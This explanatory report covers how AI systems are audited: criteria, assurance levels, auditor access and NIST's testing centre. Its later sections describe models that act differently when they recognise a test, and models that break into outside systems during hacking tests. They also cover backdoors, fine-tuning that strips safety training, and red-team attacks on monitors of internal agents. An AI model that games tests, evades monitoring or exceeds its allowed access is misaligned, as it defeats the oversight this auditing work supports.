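# Auditing AI systems: current best practice and the role of NIST in setting it

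## What an AI audit is and what NIST does

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. An auditor gathers evidence, compares it with the criteria and reports a conclusion that others can rely on. A buyer may use that conclusion to choose a product, and a regulator to decide whether a company has obeyed the law. Firms already sell AI audits and some laws already require them, but auditors have not agreed on a common method. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is one body that could supply one. It is a measurement agency that publishes voluntary guidance on AI and has helped make it possible to check practice in other fields.

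### The four parts of an audit

Auditors in most industries use the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition of an audit. The European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) reproduces it in its glossary entry *Audit*, which describes an audit as a systematic, independent and documented way of obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it meets the audit criteria. Auditors must not be responsible for what they examine. For AI, the *Glossary of Terms* from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on communications and information policy, defines an audit as an evaluation of "performance and/or process against transparent criteria".

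Under both definitions, an audit has a subject, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions about medicines. The subject of an audit might be the chatbot as it runs on the chain's website in a given month, the chain's procedures for checking and updating it, or both. One criterion might be that the chatbot never suggests a dose above the one on the label, and another that a pharmacist approves every new version before release. The evidence would include test conversations, logs of real ones, approval records and interviews with staff. In the conclusion, the auditor would state whether the chatbot or the chain met each criterion and how sure she is.

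The criteria matter most in an audit. "The chatbot is safe" would not work as a criterion, because two competent auditors could read the same conversations and disagree. The rule about doses is much better, though someone still has to decide whose label counts and how the rule applies when the customer asks about a child.

### Evaluation, red-teaming, certification and accreditation

People often use "audit" for several other activities, and the pharmacy chatbot helps to keep them apart.

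An evaluation is a measurement. For example, a laboratory asks the chatbot 2,000 questions about doses and finds that 30 of the answers give a dose above the label's limit. That result becomes part of an audit only when someone compares it with a criterion. An auditor cannot tell from it whether the pharmacist signed anything.

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for failures. Under the definition in the US military's AI lexicon on ai.mil, a red team may use any adversarial method "known or suspected to cause fault" in a system. To test the chatbot, a red team might pose as doctors or spread one dangerous question over six harmless-looking messages. If they get the chatbot to state a lethal dose, they have proved that the failure exists, but not how often ordinary customers would meet it, because their attempts don't resemble ordinary use. If they fail, a more inventive team might still succeed.

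Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product, system or organisation meets a standard. A certifier who has audited the pharmacy chain might issue a certificate for the chain to show customers and insurers. Many audits don't lead to a certificate. NTIA treats an audit as broader than a "conformity assessment", which demonstrates that something meets specified requirements. An auditor can, for instance, check only whether the chain's advertising claims about its chatbot are true.

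Accreditation applies to the organizations that do the checking, not to the chatbot. An accreditation body examines the laboratory that tested the chatbot, or the certifier that issued the certificate, and accredits it if it is competent and impartial.

All of this work is meant to provide assurance, which NTIA describes as "justified confidence" that, in the setting where it is used, a system operates in a trustworthy way and as its makers claim.

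### Who performs the audit

If the pharmacy chain's own internal audit department examines the chatbot, the audit is first-party. If the chain bought the chatbot from a software company and sends its staff to examine that company, the audit is second-party. An independent outsider conducts a third-party audit. The draft revision of ISO 19011, ISO's general guideline on auditing, concentrates on internal audits and audits of suppliers (ISO, 2025). Third-party certification has a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets requirements for certifiers, while ISO 19011 only gives advice.

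An audit by an outside firm is not necessarily a third-party audit. In a second glossary entry, which uses ISO's 2024 wording, ERA counts an audit as internal even when an external party conducts it on the organisation's behalf. A consultant whom the chain hires to review the chatbot and report privately to its managers is therefore doing an internal, or first-party, audit.

NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report based on public comments, says that internal evaluators have better access to the relevant material and that internal evaluation is more mature than independent evaluation. A company that must publish its self-assessment may also examine itself less rigorously. But the agency concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, since people may be more lenient when they assess their own work. Its evidence on maturity deserves some caution, because the commenters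 it cites on that point are the US Chamber of Commerce, three technology trade groups and the software company Workday, all of which represent or belong to the businesses that auditors would be examining.

### What accountants have and AI auditors lack

Financial auditing is the obvious model for AI auditing, and it shows how far AI auditing has to go. In the United States, generally accepted accounting principles determine matters such as when a company may count a sale as revenue. State boards license the accountants who may sign an audit. The auditor's report takes one of four standard forms. An unqualified opinion means the accounts are fair in all material respects, and a qualified opinion means they are fair apart from a named problem. An adverse opinion means they are not fair, and a disclaimer means the auditor could not obtain enough evidence to judge. A lender who has never met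 the auditor can understand the result in a minute.

Standards exist for how a company should manage its AI, but there is no generally accepted limit on how many errors an AI system may make, such as the number of wrong doses in 10,000 answers. Private bodies offer training certificates, but there is no general licence for signing AI audits. Audit reports differ in scope, length and vocabulary, so readers can seldom compare them.

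NTIA suggests that an auditor find out whether the system is fit for its purpose, whether its owner has reduced the risks "to a sufficient degree", whether the data are of "adequate provenance and quality" and whether the company has adequate controls (procedures and safeguards that limit risk). These are sensible recommendations, not a finished standard, and they set no thresholds for "adequate" or "sufficient". Two auditors could therefore work through the whole list in good faith and reach opposite verdicts on the same chatbot.

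Legal liability makes the problem harder. Financial auditors can be liable for false assurance, and one commenter told NTIA that if AI auditors faced the same risk, their audits should come as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. NTIA expected that auditors might have to weigh many factors instead where consensus standards are missing, and it considered disclosure of scope and method critical in either case. But questions with clear answers tend to concern paperwork, such as whether a pharmacist signed the release form. Customers care about whether the chatbot's advice is good enough for someone frightened late at night, and that question has no yes-or-no answer.

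The model has also failed. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's largest accounting firms, gave the energy company Enron clean opinions before Enron collapsed in 2001. Agreed criteria, licences and standard forms did not prevent this, but investigators could use them afterwards to judge the auditor's work. Critics of an AI auditor would have much less to judge its work against today.

### Why learned systems are hard to audit

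AI systems would be harder to audit than accounts even if AI auditors had the institutions that accountants have. In a conventional program, a programmer writes a rule such as "if the dose exceeds the maximum on the label, refuse", and an auditor can find and read that line. Developers build a machine-learning system by giving it a great many examples while an automatic procedure adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs come close to what the developers want. Nobody writes the rule about doses, so there is no line to read. Researchers can interpret some of what happens inside the weights, but not well enough for an auditor to predict from them how the system will behave. Auditors therefore have to infer its behaviour largely from samples of what it does.

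Most chatbots choose each next word partly at random from a set of likely ones, so the same question can produce a correct answer one time and a wrong one the next. Suppose that for one of the many questions customers might ask, the chatbot gives a dangerous dose in one of every 200 answers, and that each answer is independent of the others. A tester who asks the question ten times has a 95 percent chance of seeing no dangerous answer. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, she must ask about 600 times, because the probability of 600 safe answers in a row is 0.995 to the power of 600, or roughly 5 percent.

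Behaviour also depends on context. The chatbot's answer may change with the earlier messages in the conversation, the customer's language, the documents it can look up and the pharmacy chain's standing instructions, which the customer can't see. The same underlying model used in a school is in effect a different system to audit. A good result from testing the model alone therefore does not show that the pharmacy's chatbot will do well, which is why NTIA wants auditors to judge a system in its "intended, likely, or actual deployment context".

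A chatbot can change after it has been audited. The model's maker may replace the model with a new version, or the company using the chatbot may rewrite its instructions. Because the same weights produce all of the chatbot's behaviour, retraining that fixes one fault can cause another where nobody thought to look. An AI auditor's conclusion therefore applies to one version on one date, whereas an accountant audits figures that stay fixed once the financial year closes. Someone has to decide how large a change to the system invalidates the auditor's conclusion.

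The Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) contrasts AI safety with car safety, where government researchers crash cars with dummies inside into walls and publish the data. A crash test is informative because the next car off the production line has the same structure as the wrecked one. Testers can get part of that stability for AI by freezing a version, but they cannot list in advance every conversation it will have. Audits can still be useful, just as drug regulators can use statistical evidence from trials to approve medicines whose workings nobody fully understands. But an honest auditor will usually report rates, conditions and dates, and will seldom call an AI system simply "safe".

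### NIST and its AI centre

NIST specializes in measurement under uncertainty. Congress founded the agency in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and it is now part of the Department of Commerce. It maintains the country's standards for units such as the second and the kilogram, calibrates instruments, sells reference materials of known composition and accredits laboratories. NIST is not a regulator, so it cannot order a developer to submit to an audit, fine one that fails or take a product off the market. A company may ignore its AI guidance unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes it compulsory. Federal law does this in computer security, where agencies must follow certain NIST standards for their own computers. Even without compulsion, NIST expects its work to help shape AI standards abroad because it includes international experts in most of its processes.

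NIST's AI testing centre has had three names in three years. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change set out in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. The third name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, was in use by 12 October 2026, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). It is also the title of NIST's web page on the centre's work.

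That page lists six tasks for CAISI. It is to write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, help industry develop voluntary standards, and sign voluntary agreements with developers. It also leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The remaining tasks concern foreign systems, coordination with other agencies and American interests abroad. Nearly all the technical work is evaluation and guidance, and none of the six tasks is an audit of how a developer runs its organisation.

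The "Super Intelligence" in the name comes from Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, in which President Donald Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. Technologists normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond any human's, but the order sets no such threshold. It borrows the existing statutory definition of AI, so the two terms mean the same thing in federal documents, and the pharmacy chatbot counts as super intelligence too. The lawyer Jennifer Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, pointed out that statutes keep the old term for now and that existing regulations and contracts don't need to be rewritten. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on the websites of several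 departments, while California's governor has told state agencies to go on using "artificial intelligence". NIST's topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), has the new title but still links to the agency's "AI Risk Management Framework".

An auditor examining the pharmacy chatbot today would have to choose many of her own criteria, negotiate her own access, decide how many test conversations were enough, and design her own report format. What does a competent audit require at each of these steps, and who should set those requirements?

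## Deciding what to audit, against which criteria, and how thoroughly

Before testing anything, an auditor has to decide what to examine, what counts as a pass and how much confidence the conclusion should give. Auditors call this scoping, and the largest AI developers will soon have to do it. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House in early December 2026 to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish. The September accord behind it calls for independent assessments but doesn't define who may conduct them or what independence requires. Desai (2026) warned in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Her firm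 sells such assessments, so she would gain from stricter rules.

### The organisation, the model or the application

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) sorts audits into three layers. A governance audit examines the company that develops a model, including how it makes decisions and who is accountable for them. A model audit examines the model after its initial training but before anyone adapts it to a particular use. An application audit examines a product built on the model, before launch and while people use it. For the pharmacy chatbot, the governance auditor would examine the company that trained the underlying model, and the application auditor would test the chatbot on the chain's website.

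The governance auditor reviews the developer's procedures, documents how it built the model and maps who is responsible for which failures. She may learn that the developer kept good records of its training data and that a named executive can stop a release, but she won't learn what the chatbot tells a customer about ibuprofen. Mökander and colleagues don't propose governance audits for companies that, like the pharmacy chain, build on other firms' models, because there are too many of them. An application auditor would check that the chain has plans for monitoring and for handling failures, but under their scheme nobody examines how the chain is run. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that no existing proposal has auditors check whether a developer's staff understand their own systems.

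For model audits, Mökander and colleagues suggest measuring at least performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, truthfulness and how hard it is to extract training data. They chose properties that are relevant to social risks, carry over to products and can be measured with existing tools. Those conditions exclude many properties, such as unjust discrimination, which depends on the setting and on local law, so a model auditor can say little about it. The auditor also doesn't see how the pharmacy chain has set up its chatbot.

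An application auditor sees what customers see and needs the least access of the three. But if the chatbot gets children's doses wrong, she may be unable to tell whether the training data or the chain's instructions caused the error. She also won't know that the developer plans to replace the model next month.

Mökander and colleagues propose connecting the layers. Model auditors would list a model's known limitations, application auditors would check that products respect them, and governance auditors would check that the developer learns from failures in use. Governance and model audits would be compulsory for all developers, while application audits would be used more selectively. The proposal does not specify who would run this system. For now, most auditors will have to choose one layer, and the choice should depend on the decision the audit will inform. A pharmacy regulator needs an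 application audit of the chatbot, while a government worried about the theft of a model's weights needs a governance audit of the developer.

### From a claim to a criterion

Companies usually describe safety in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case about misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) into eight numbered claims, including that models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. An auditor can examine these claims one at a time, but still needs numbers for "unlikely" and "low".

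A numerical score alone is not enough to establish that a model is truthful. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions in 38 fields, gives a model a percentage score for truthfulness. Mökander and colleagues caution that a model with a high score may still be untruthful in a specialised field. They also cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

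Suppose the pharmacy chain claims that its chatbot "does not give dangerous dosing advice". An auditor could turn this into the criterion that, on a defined population of questions, the chatbot gives at most 1 dangerous answer in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. To meet the confidence requirement, she must design the test so that a chatbot with a true rate above the limit has no more than a 5 percent chance of passing. She can't use statistics alone to decide which questions belong in the population, what counts as a dangerous answer, or where to set the limit.

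The auditor has to decide where the test questions come from. Logs of real conversations reflect ordinary use, including misspellings and customers who leave out their age, but they may contain few of the rare and dangerous cases. Questions written by pharmacists cover those cases but include them more often than they occur in practice. If the chain picks the questions, it can leave out the hard ones. Even with a fair sample, the overall rate of dangerous answers can obscure a serious fault. If 1 percent of the questions concern children and the chatbot answers one in 20 of those dangerously, but makes no other mistakes, its overall rate is 1 in 2,000, which is within the limit. A careful auditor would therefore set a separate limit for children's doses.

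"Dangerous" needs a definition too. A dose above the maximum on the label clearly counts. It is less clear whether a normal adult dose counts if the customer has just mentioned kidney disease, or whether a correct dose counts if the chatbot doesn't warn against repeating it within four hours. The chain could also meet this part of the criterion with a useless chatbot that refuses every question about doses, so the auditor needs a second criterion for how many questions it must answer helpfully.

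Two pharmacists could then reasonably judge the answers separately, with a third to settle disagreements. The chain's own staff may judge the chatbot too leniently. If another AI model judges the answers, the auditor must first check its verdicts against those of pharmacists.

The criterion must also name the underlying model, the chain's instructions, the documents the chatbot can consult and the dates of the test. Otherwise the chain could give the auditor a more cautious chatbot than its customers get. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) shows that an auditor who relies on a single dedicated test connection cannot detect such a switch, and recommends that auditors also collect answers from the public service.

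Someone still has to set the limit. If the chatbot answers 10,000 dosing questions a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means ten dangerous answers daily. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm those answers would do and where customers would otherwise get their advice. This is a judgement about acceptable risk, and a regulator or standards body has a better claim to make it than an auditor the chain is paying.

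All these decisions have to be made before the test. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of earlier audits, notes that auditors can almost always find some measure that suggests a problem. A company can presumably find a flattering one just as easily. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend pre-registration, in which auditors write down their questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results.

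Vague criteria can let inadequate testing pass, as an example from forensic science shows. US crime laboratories use software to interpret DNA mixtures, and a 2020 standard, ASB 018, covers how they should test it before using it in criminal cases. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, compared five public test reports with the standard and found that all five could count as compliant. But the laboratories had mostly tested the software in isolation, and its output depends heavily on an analyst's choices, such as how many people contributed to the sample. The standard's drafters also wanted laboratories to restrict the software's use where it had failed, and none of the five did so. Jin and colleagues blame undefined terms and requirements to "address" or "consider" something, which a laboratory can meet with little or no testing. Five reports are a small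 sample, but the consequences can be serious because courts may rely on compliance. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted compliance with ASB 018 and similar standards in favour of admitting such software's results as evidence.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Two auditors can apply the same criterion and do very different amounts of work, so accountants declare a level of assurance. *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, from ICAEW (a professional body for accountants in England and Wales), explains the two levels in the international standard ISAE 3000. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, though never to zero, and states her conclusion positively (for example, that the system meets the criterion). For limited assurance, she collects less evidence and states her conclusion negatively (for example, that she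 found nothing to suggest the system fails the criterion). ICAEW's *Limited vs reasonable assurance* adds that reasonable assurance typically requires larger samples and different kinds of tests.

With reasonable assurance, an auditor might write, "In our opinion, the chatbot met the criterion in November." With limited assurance, she would write that nothing had come to her attention to suggest that it had not. The second statement can rest on much less evidence than its wording suggests. She could truthfully write it after reading the chain's own test results and repeating a hundred of the questions. Limited assurance also covers a wide range, from just above inconsequential to just below reasonable, according to the consultancy Dawgen Global, which warns company boards that two limited-assurance reports may not be comparable.

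The 95 percent in the chatbot criterion covers only the uncertainty that comes from sampling, so it differs from the level of assurance. An auditor could test thousands of questions, reach 95 percent confidence and still provide only limited assurance, because she had relied on the chain's word that she was testing the live chatbot.

The choice between limited and reasonable assurance depends mainly on how much a wrong conclusion would harm the people who rely on the report. AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, from Australia's auditing standards board, says that the consequences may be so great that only reasonable assurance is useful to them. Limited assurance might be enough for a chatbot that gives shop opening hours, but it is a poor basis for trusting one that recommends drug doses.

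### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues extended this idea to frontier developers, whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best. Their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves, not how safe the company is. An auditor could in principle conclude, at a high level of assurance, that a company's safeguards are very poor. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) instead combines confidence and safety in a single grade. Its lowest rating means the auditor had too little access, and the next means the system falls below basic industry expectations. The worst stage of the system's life cycle determines the overall grade. A single grade is easier for buyers to use, but they could mistake a company that limits access for an unsafe one.

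| Level | Time and access | Main evidence | What the auditor can detect | What she can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, with safeguards on or off; a few internal documents | Private tests for dangerous capabilities, some red-teaming, interviews with key staff | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Intentional concealment, undisclosed systems, practice that differs from the documents |
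| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, samples of training logs, safety documents, staff in several departments | Repeats of some company tests, extensive red-teaming, records of release decisions | Negligence, basic security failures, cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, relevant staff and decisions | Continuous monitoring, accounts of how the company uses its computing power | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, tampered hardware |
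| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in cryptography |

At AAL-1 the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells her. She might report that she found no evidence in three weeks of testing that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Readers can infer little from this about the company's other systems, and the finding soon goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage.

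The main change at AAL-2 is that the auditor bases her conclusions mainly on evidence she has gathered herself. She repeats some of the company's tests and confirms that the model she examined is the one customers use. She still assumes that the parts she sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving her. At AAL-3 she drops most of that trust, and everything the company does is in scope unless someone shows otherwise. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and might be used to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

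Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A leading company might be, for example, one that has produced a system within three months of the state of the art in the past year. They estimate very roughly that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

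These levels give buyers and auditors a useful vocabulary, but the paper's account of what an auditor can detect at each level rests on expert judgement, not measured detection rates. Several of the paper's many co-authors also work for organisations that carry out AI assessments. The levels don't apply to the pharmacy chain, because the paper leaves out companies that only use other firms' models.

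### When a narrow scope misleads

A favourable audit of a small part of a system can mislead readers into thinking the whole system has been approved, even if everything in the report is true. HireVue, which sells AI for recruitment, hired the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's consultancy to audit its systems. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), which summarises an article in The Markup, the audit covered a narrow use, but HireVue presented it as clearing the company. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) reports that critics of an audit of Pymetrics, another recruitment company, similarly objected that it covered only technical matters, and also that the company had funded the researchers.

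Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which this happens at frontier developers. An auditor may examine the flagship product while a riskier model runs inside the company. The company may change a filter or give the model a new tool after the auditor has tested it. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may do harm as part of an agent that carries out long chains of actions. Finally, the company may protect its public product well but its model weights poorly, and a thief could run the weights without any of the safeguards. They conclude that auditors should treat the whole company as the main unit of analysis, even when an audit covers only part of it.

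One objection to auditing a whole frontier developer is that nobody can yet do it to a high standard. The paper itself describes AAL-3 as very difficult at present and AAL-4 as infeasible, and Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues for small audits. It proposes a "criterion audit", in which the auditor checks a short list of necessary conditions and publishes both the criteria and the results. The method adapts to many uses at modest cost, and outsiders can see exactly what the auditor checked.

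A narrow audit can still produce findings unfavorable to the company. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers one section of a February 2026 report, in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

An audit can also be broad in one respect and narrow in another. METR's pilot *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* assessed Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI as companies instead of testing one model at a time, but it covered only the risk of misalignment in AI agents that the companies used internally.

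An auditor may review different parts of the same document at different depths, so saying only that it reviewed the document doesn't show how thorough each review was. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also gave METR extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the relevant early-warning threshold.

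The reply therefore justifies narrow audits but not broad claims based on them. If an auditor has tested one version of the pharmacy chatbot on questions about adult doses, she should state that scope in the same sentence as her verdict, and the chain should not advertise a "safety audit". She also needs the right to widen the scope if she finds something worrying, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. This is compatible with fixing the criteria in advance, as long as she can add tests but not drop ones the chatbot is failing.

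## Getting access to the evidence

After settling the scope and criteria, an auditor needs evidence, most of which is controlled by the company being audited. Outside auditors of frontier models can often only send questions and read the answers, and Brundage and colleagues note that even this is at the developer's discretion. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes what auditors miss as a result. It distinguishes black-box access (outputs only), grey-box access (some internal information), white-box access (everything inside the model) and "outside-the-box" access (documents, training data and other information about how the company built and uses the system).

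### Outputs only

An auditor with only black-box access can measure how often the pharmacy chatbot gives dangerous answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least this much access, because the answers are concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. Black-box testing works on any type of model and carries fewer risks for the company than deeper access.

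Black-box results can differ from how the system behaves in practice, although the same paper says they are guaranteed to match. A company can switch in a more cautious version for the test. As Casper and colleagues point out, a developer that knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August 2026 risk report and concedes that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

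Even when the company is honest, no finite number of black-box tests can prove, without further assumptions, that a failure doesn't exist. The auditor also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If the pharmacy chain's chatbot declines to state a lethal dose, she can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer, which will matter if the chain changes the filter. Asking the chatbot is little help, because language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to reflect how they made them.

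### A partial view of the internals

Grey-box access may include the probability that a language model assigns to each possible next word. With these probabilities, an auditor might need to ask a question only once to see that the chatbot had a 0.5 percent chance of writing a dangerous dose. Without them, she would have to ask about 600 times to catch an error that appears once in 200 answers. The probability would apply only to that exact conversation, so she would still need a good sample of questions.

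Some developers also share a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR received the raw notes of internal models from the four companies it assessed. An auditor may learn from these notes that a model suspected it was being tested or considered giving a misleading answer, but they are not guaranteed to be an accurate record of its reasoning.

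An auditor with deeper access can also examine the activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes an input. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a model tells users what they want to hear about politics. With only the outputs, she can only collect examples of even-handed answers. With the activations, she can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no probe can do this, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics, which is much better evidence than the examples that it isn't adjusting its answers to suit the user.

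Auditors can also use probes to look for lies, but results so far are mixed. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested probes on four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion weights. They started with the text of each reply, added the word probabilities, and then added the model's layers one at a time, starting nearest the output. Only the first of these layers was crucial. More access did not always help the probes detect kinds of lies that were absent from their training data. Earlier work by other researchers found that probes with internal access were only slightly better than methods without it.

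### Full weights and fine-tuning

An auditor who has a model's weights can calculate how each small change to an input would push the model towards a failure, then use this to build an attack step by step instead of guessing. The most effective attacks of this kind often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be very unlikely to think of them. Outsiders can get part of this benefit without the developer's help. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who built them on an openly available model and then tried them on the closed one. But if an attack built on another model fails, the auditor learns little about whether one built using the closed model's own weights would work.

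An auditor can also disturb the model's activations directly instead of changing its input. This makes some failures easier to find, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. If the model keeps working properly under such interference, the auditor has stronger grounds for confidence than if it only answers a list of hostile questions properly. However, some of the failures found this way may be ones that no customer could cause.

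With fine-tuning access, the auditor can train the model further. Developers teach models to refuse dangerous requests, but the knowledge often remains, and researchers have almost entirely undone a model's safety training by training it on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who does the same can find out what the model would do for someone who stole its weights or for a customer allowed to fine-tune it. This test is much less useful for the pharmacy chatbot, because its customers can't retrain it.

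Full access also lets a second auditor check the first one's work. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, said in October 2026 that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### How much deeper access helps

Auditing games are a direct way to compare levels of access. Researchers give a model a hidden objective, and teams of auditors try to discover it. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary of a game that Marks and co-authors ran in 2025, auditors with the weights and the training data uncovered the objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. The result supports deeper access, but it does not separate the value of the weights from that of the training data, so an auditor who could negotiate for only one would not know which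 to choose.

Goyal and colleagues tried to separate such effects. Besides the test on lies, they ran two experiments on small classifiers they trained themselves. In each, they varied how far the auditor could see into the model, how many queries she could make and how much computing capacity her probe had.

In one experiment, on discrimination, the auditor had to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. The test used 1,650 classifiers with gaps of different sizes. More queries and a larger probe improved the estimates more than deeper access did. In the other experiment, on cheating, the auditor had to tell whether the developer had reported the classifier's real response to a query or its response to a different input. Deeper access was decisive here, and the classifier's early layers helped most, presumably because they still carry clear traces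 of the actual input.

Auditors can use these findings when negotiating access. If the maker of the pharmacy's model won't reveal its internals, an auditor who is measuring the rate of dangerous answers can reasonably ask for more queries instead. Extra queries are a poor substitute if she suspects that the company is doctoring the answers. The exact trade-off between queries and internal access won't carry over to frontier models, because these classifiers were tiny and trained on artificial data. A cleverer auditor might also do better than these probes did with the same resources.

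### Documents, training data and staff

Some evidence exists only outside the model. Suppose the pharmacist at the chain has approved every new version of the chatbot within a minute of receiving it. An auditor could learn this from the approval records, but not from talking to the chatbot or studying its weights.

Casper and colleagues describe several uses for such material. An auditor can see from the developer's own test results where the company has already looked, and then look elsewhere. Notes on method may reveal shortcuts, such as relying on an unrepresentative group of people to rate the model's answers. She can also check the training data for her test questions, since having learned from them would inflate the model's score. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful material and images of child abuse that others had overlooked. An auditor may also need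 the software that surrounds a model and lets it act as an agent. Solaiman warned that an evaluator who tests only the model can miss the effect of this software, and that better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

Auditors who spend time inside a company can test safeguards that customers never see. METR lists two such exercises in 2026. In the first, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. In the second, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

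A company can leave out important records without meaning to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns tests of hacking ability in which a configuration error gave the company's models internet access they were not supposed to have. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and in July disclosed three cases in which a model had broken into a real outside system. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Nothing suggests that the company was hiding the fourth incident, but an auditor who had accepted its first search would have reported the wrong number. An auditor should at least ask how a company selected the records it hands over, and ideally should run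 the search herself.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how much the terms of access affect what an auditor can say. For its October review, METR saw only the internal version of the report. It assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that this was correct, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their agreement is weak, and it may not apply to the next model, which may be more capable.

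The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. After seeing them, METR thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's pre-publication check.

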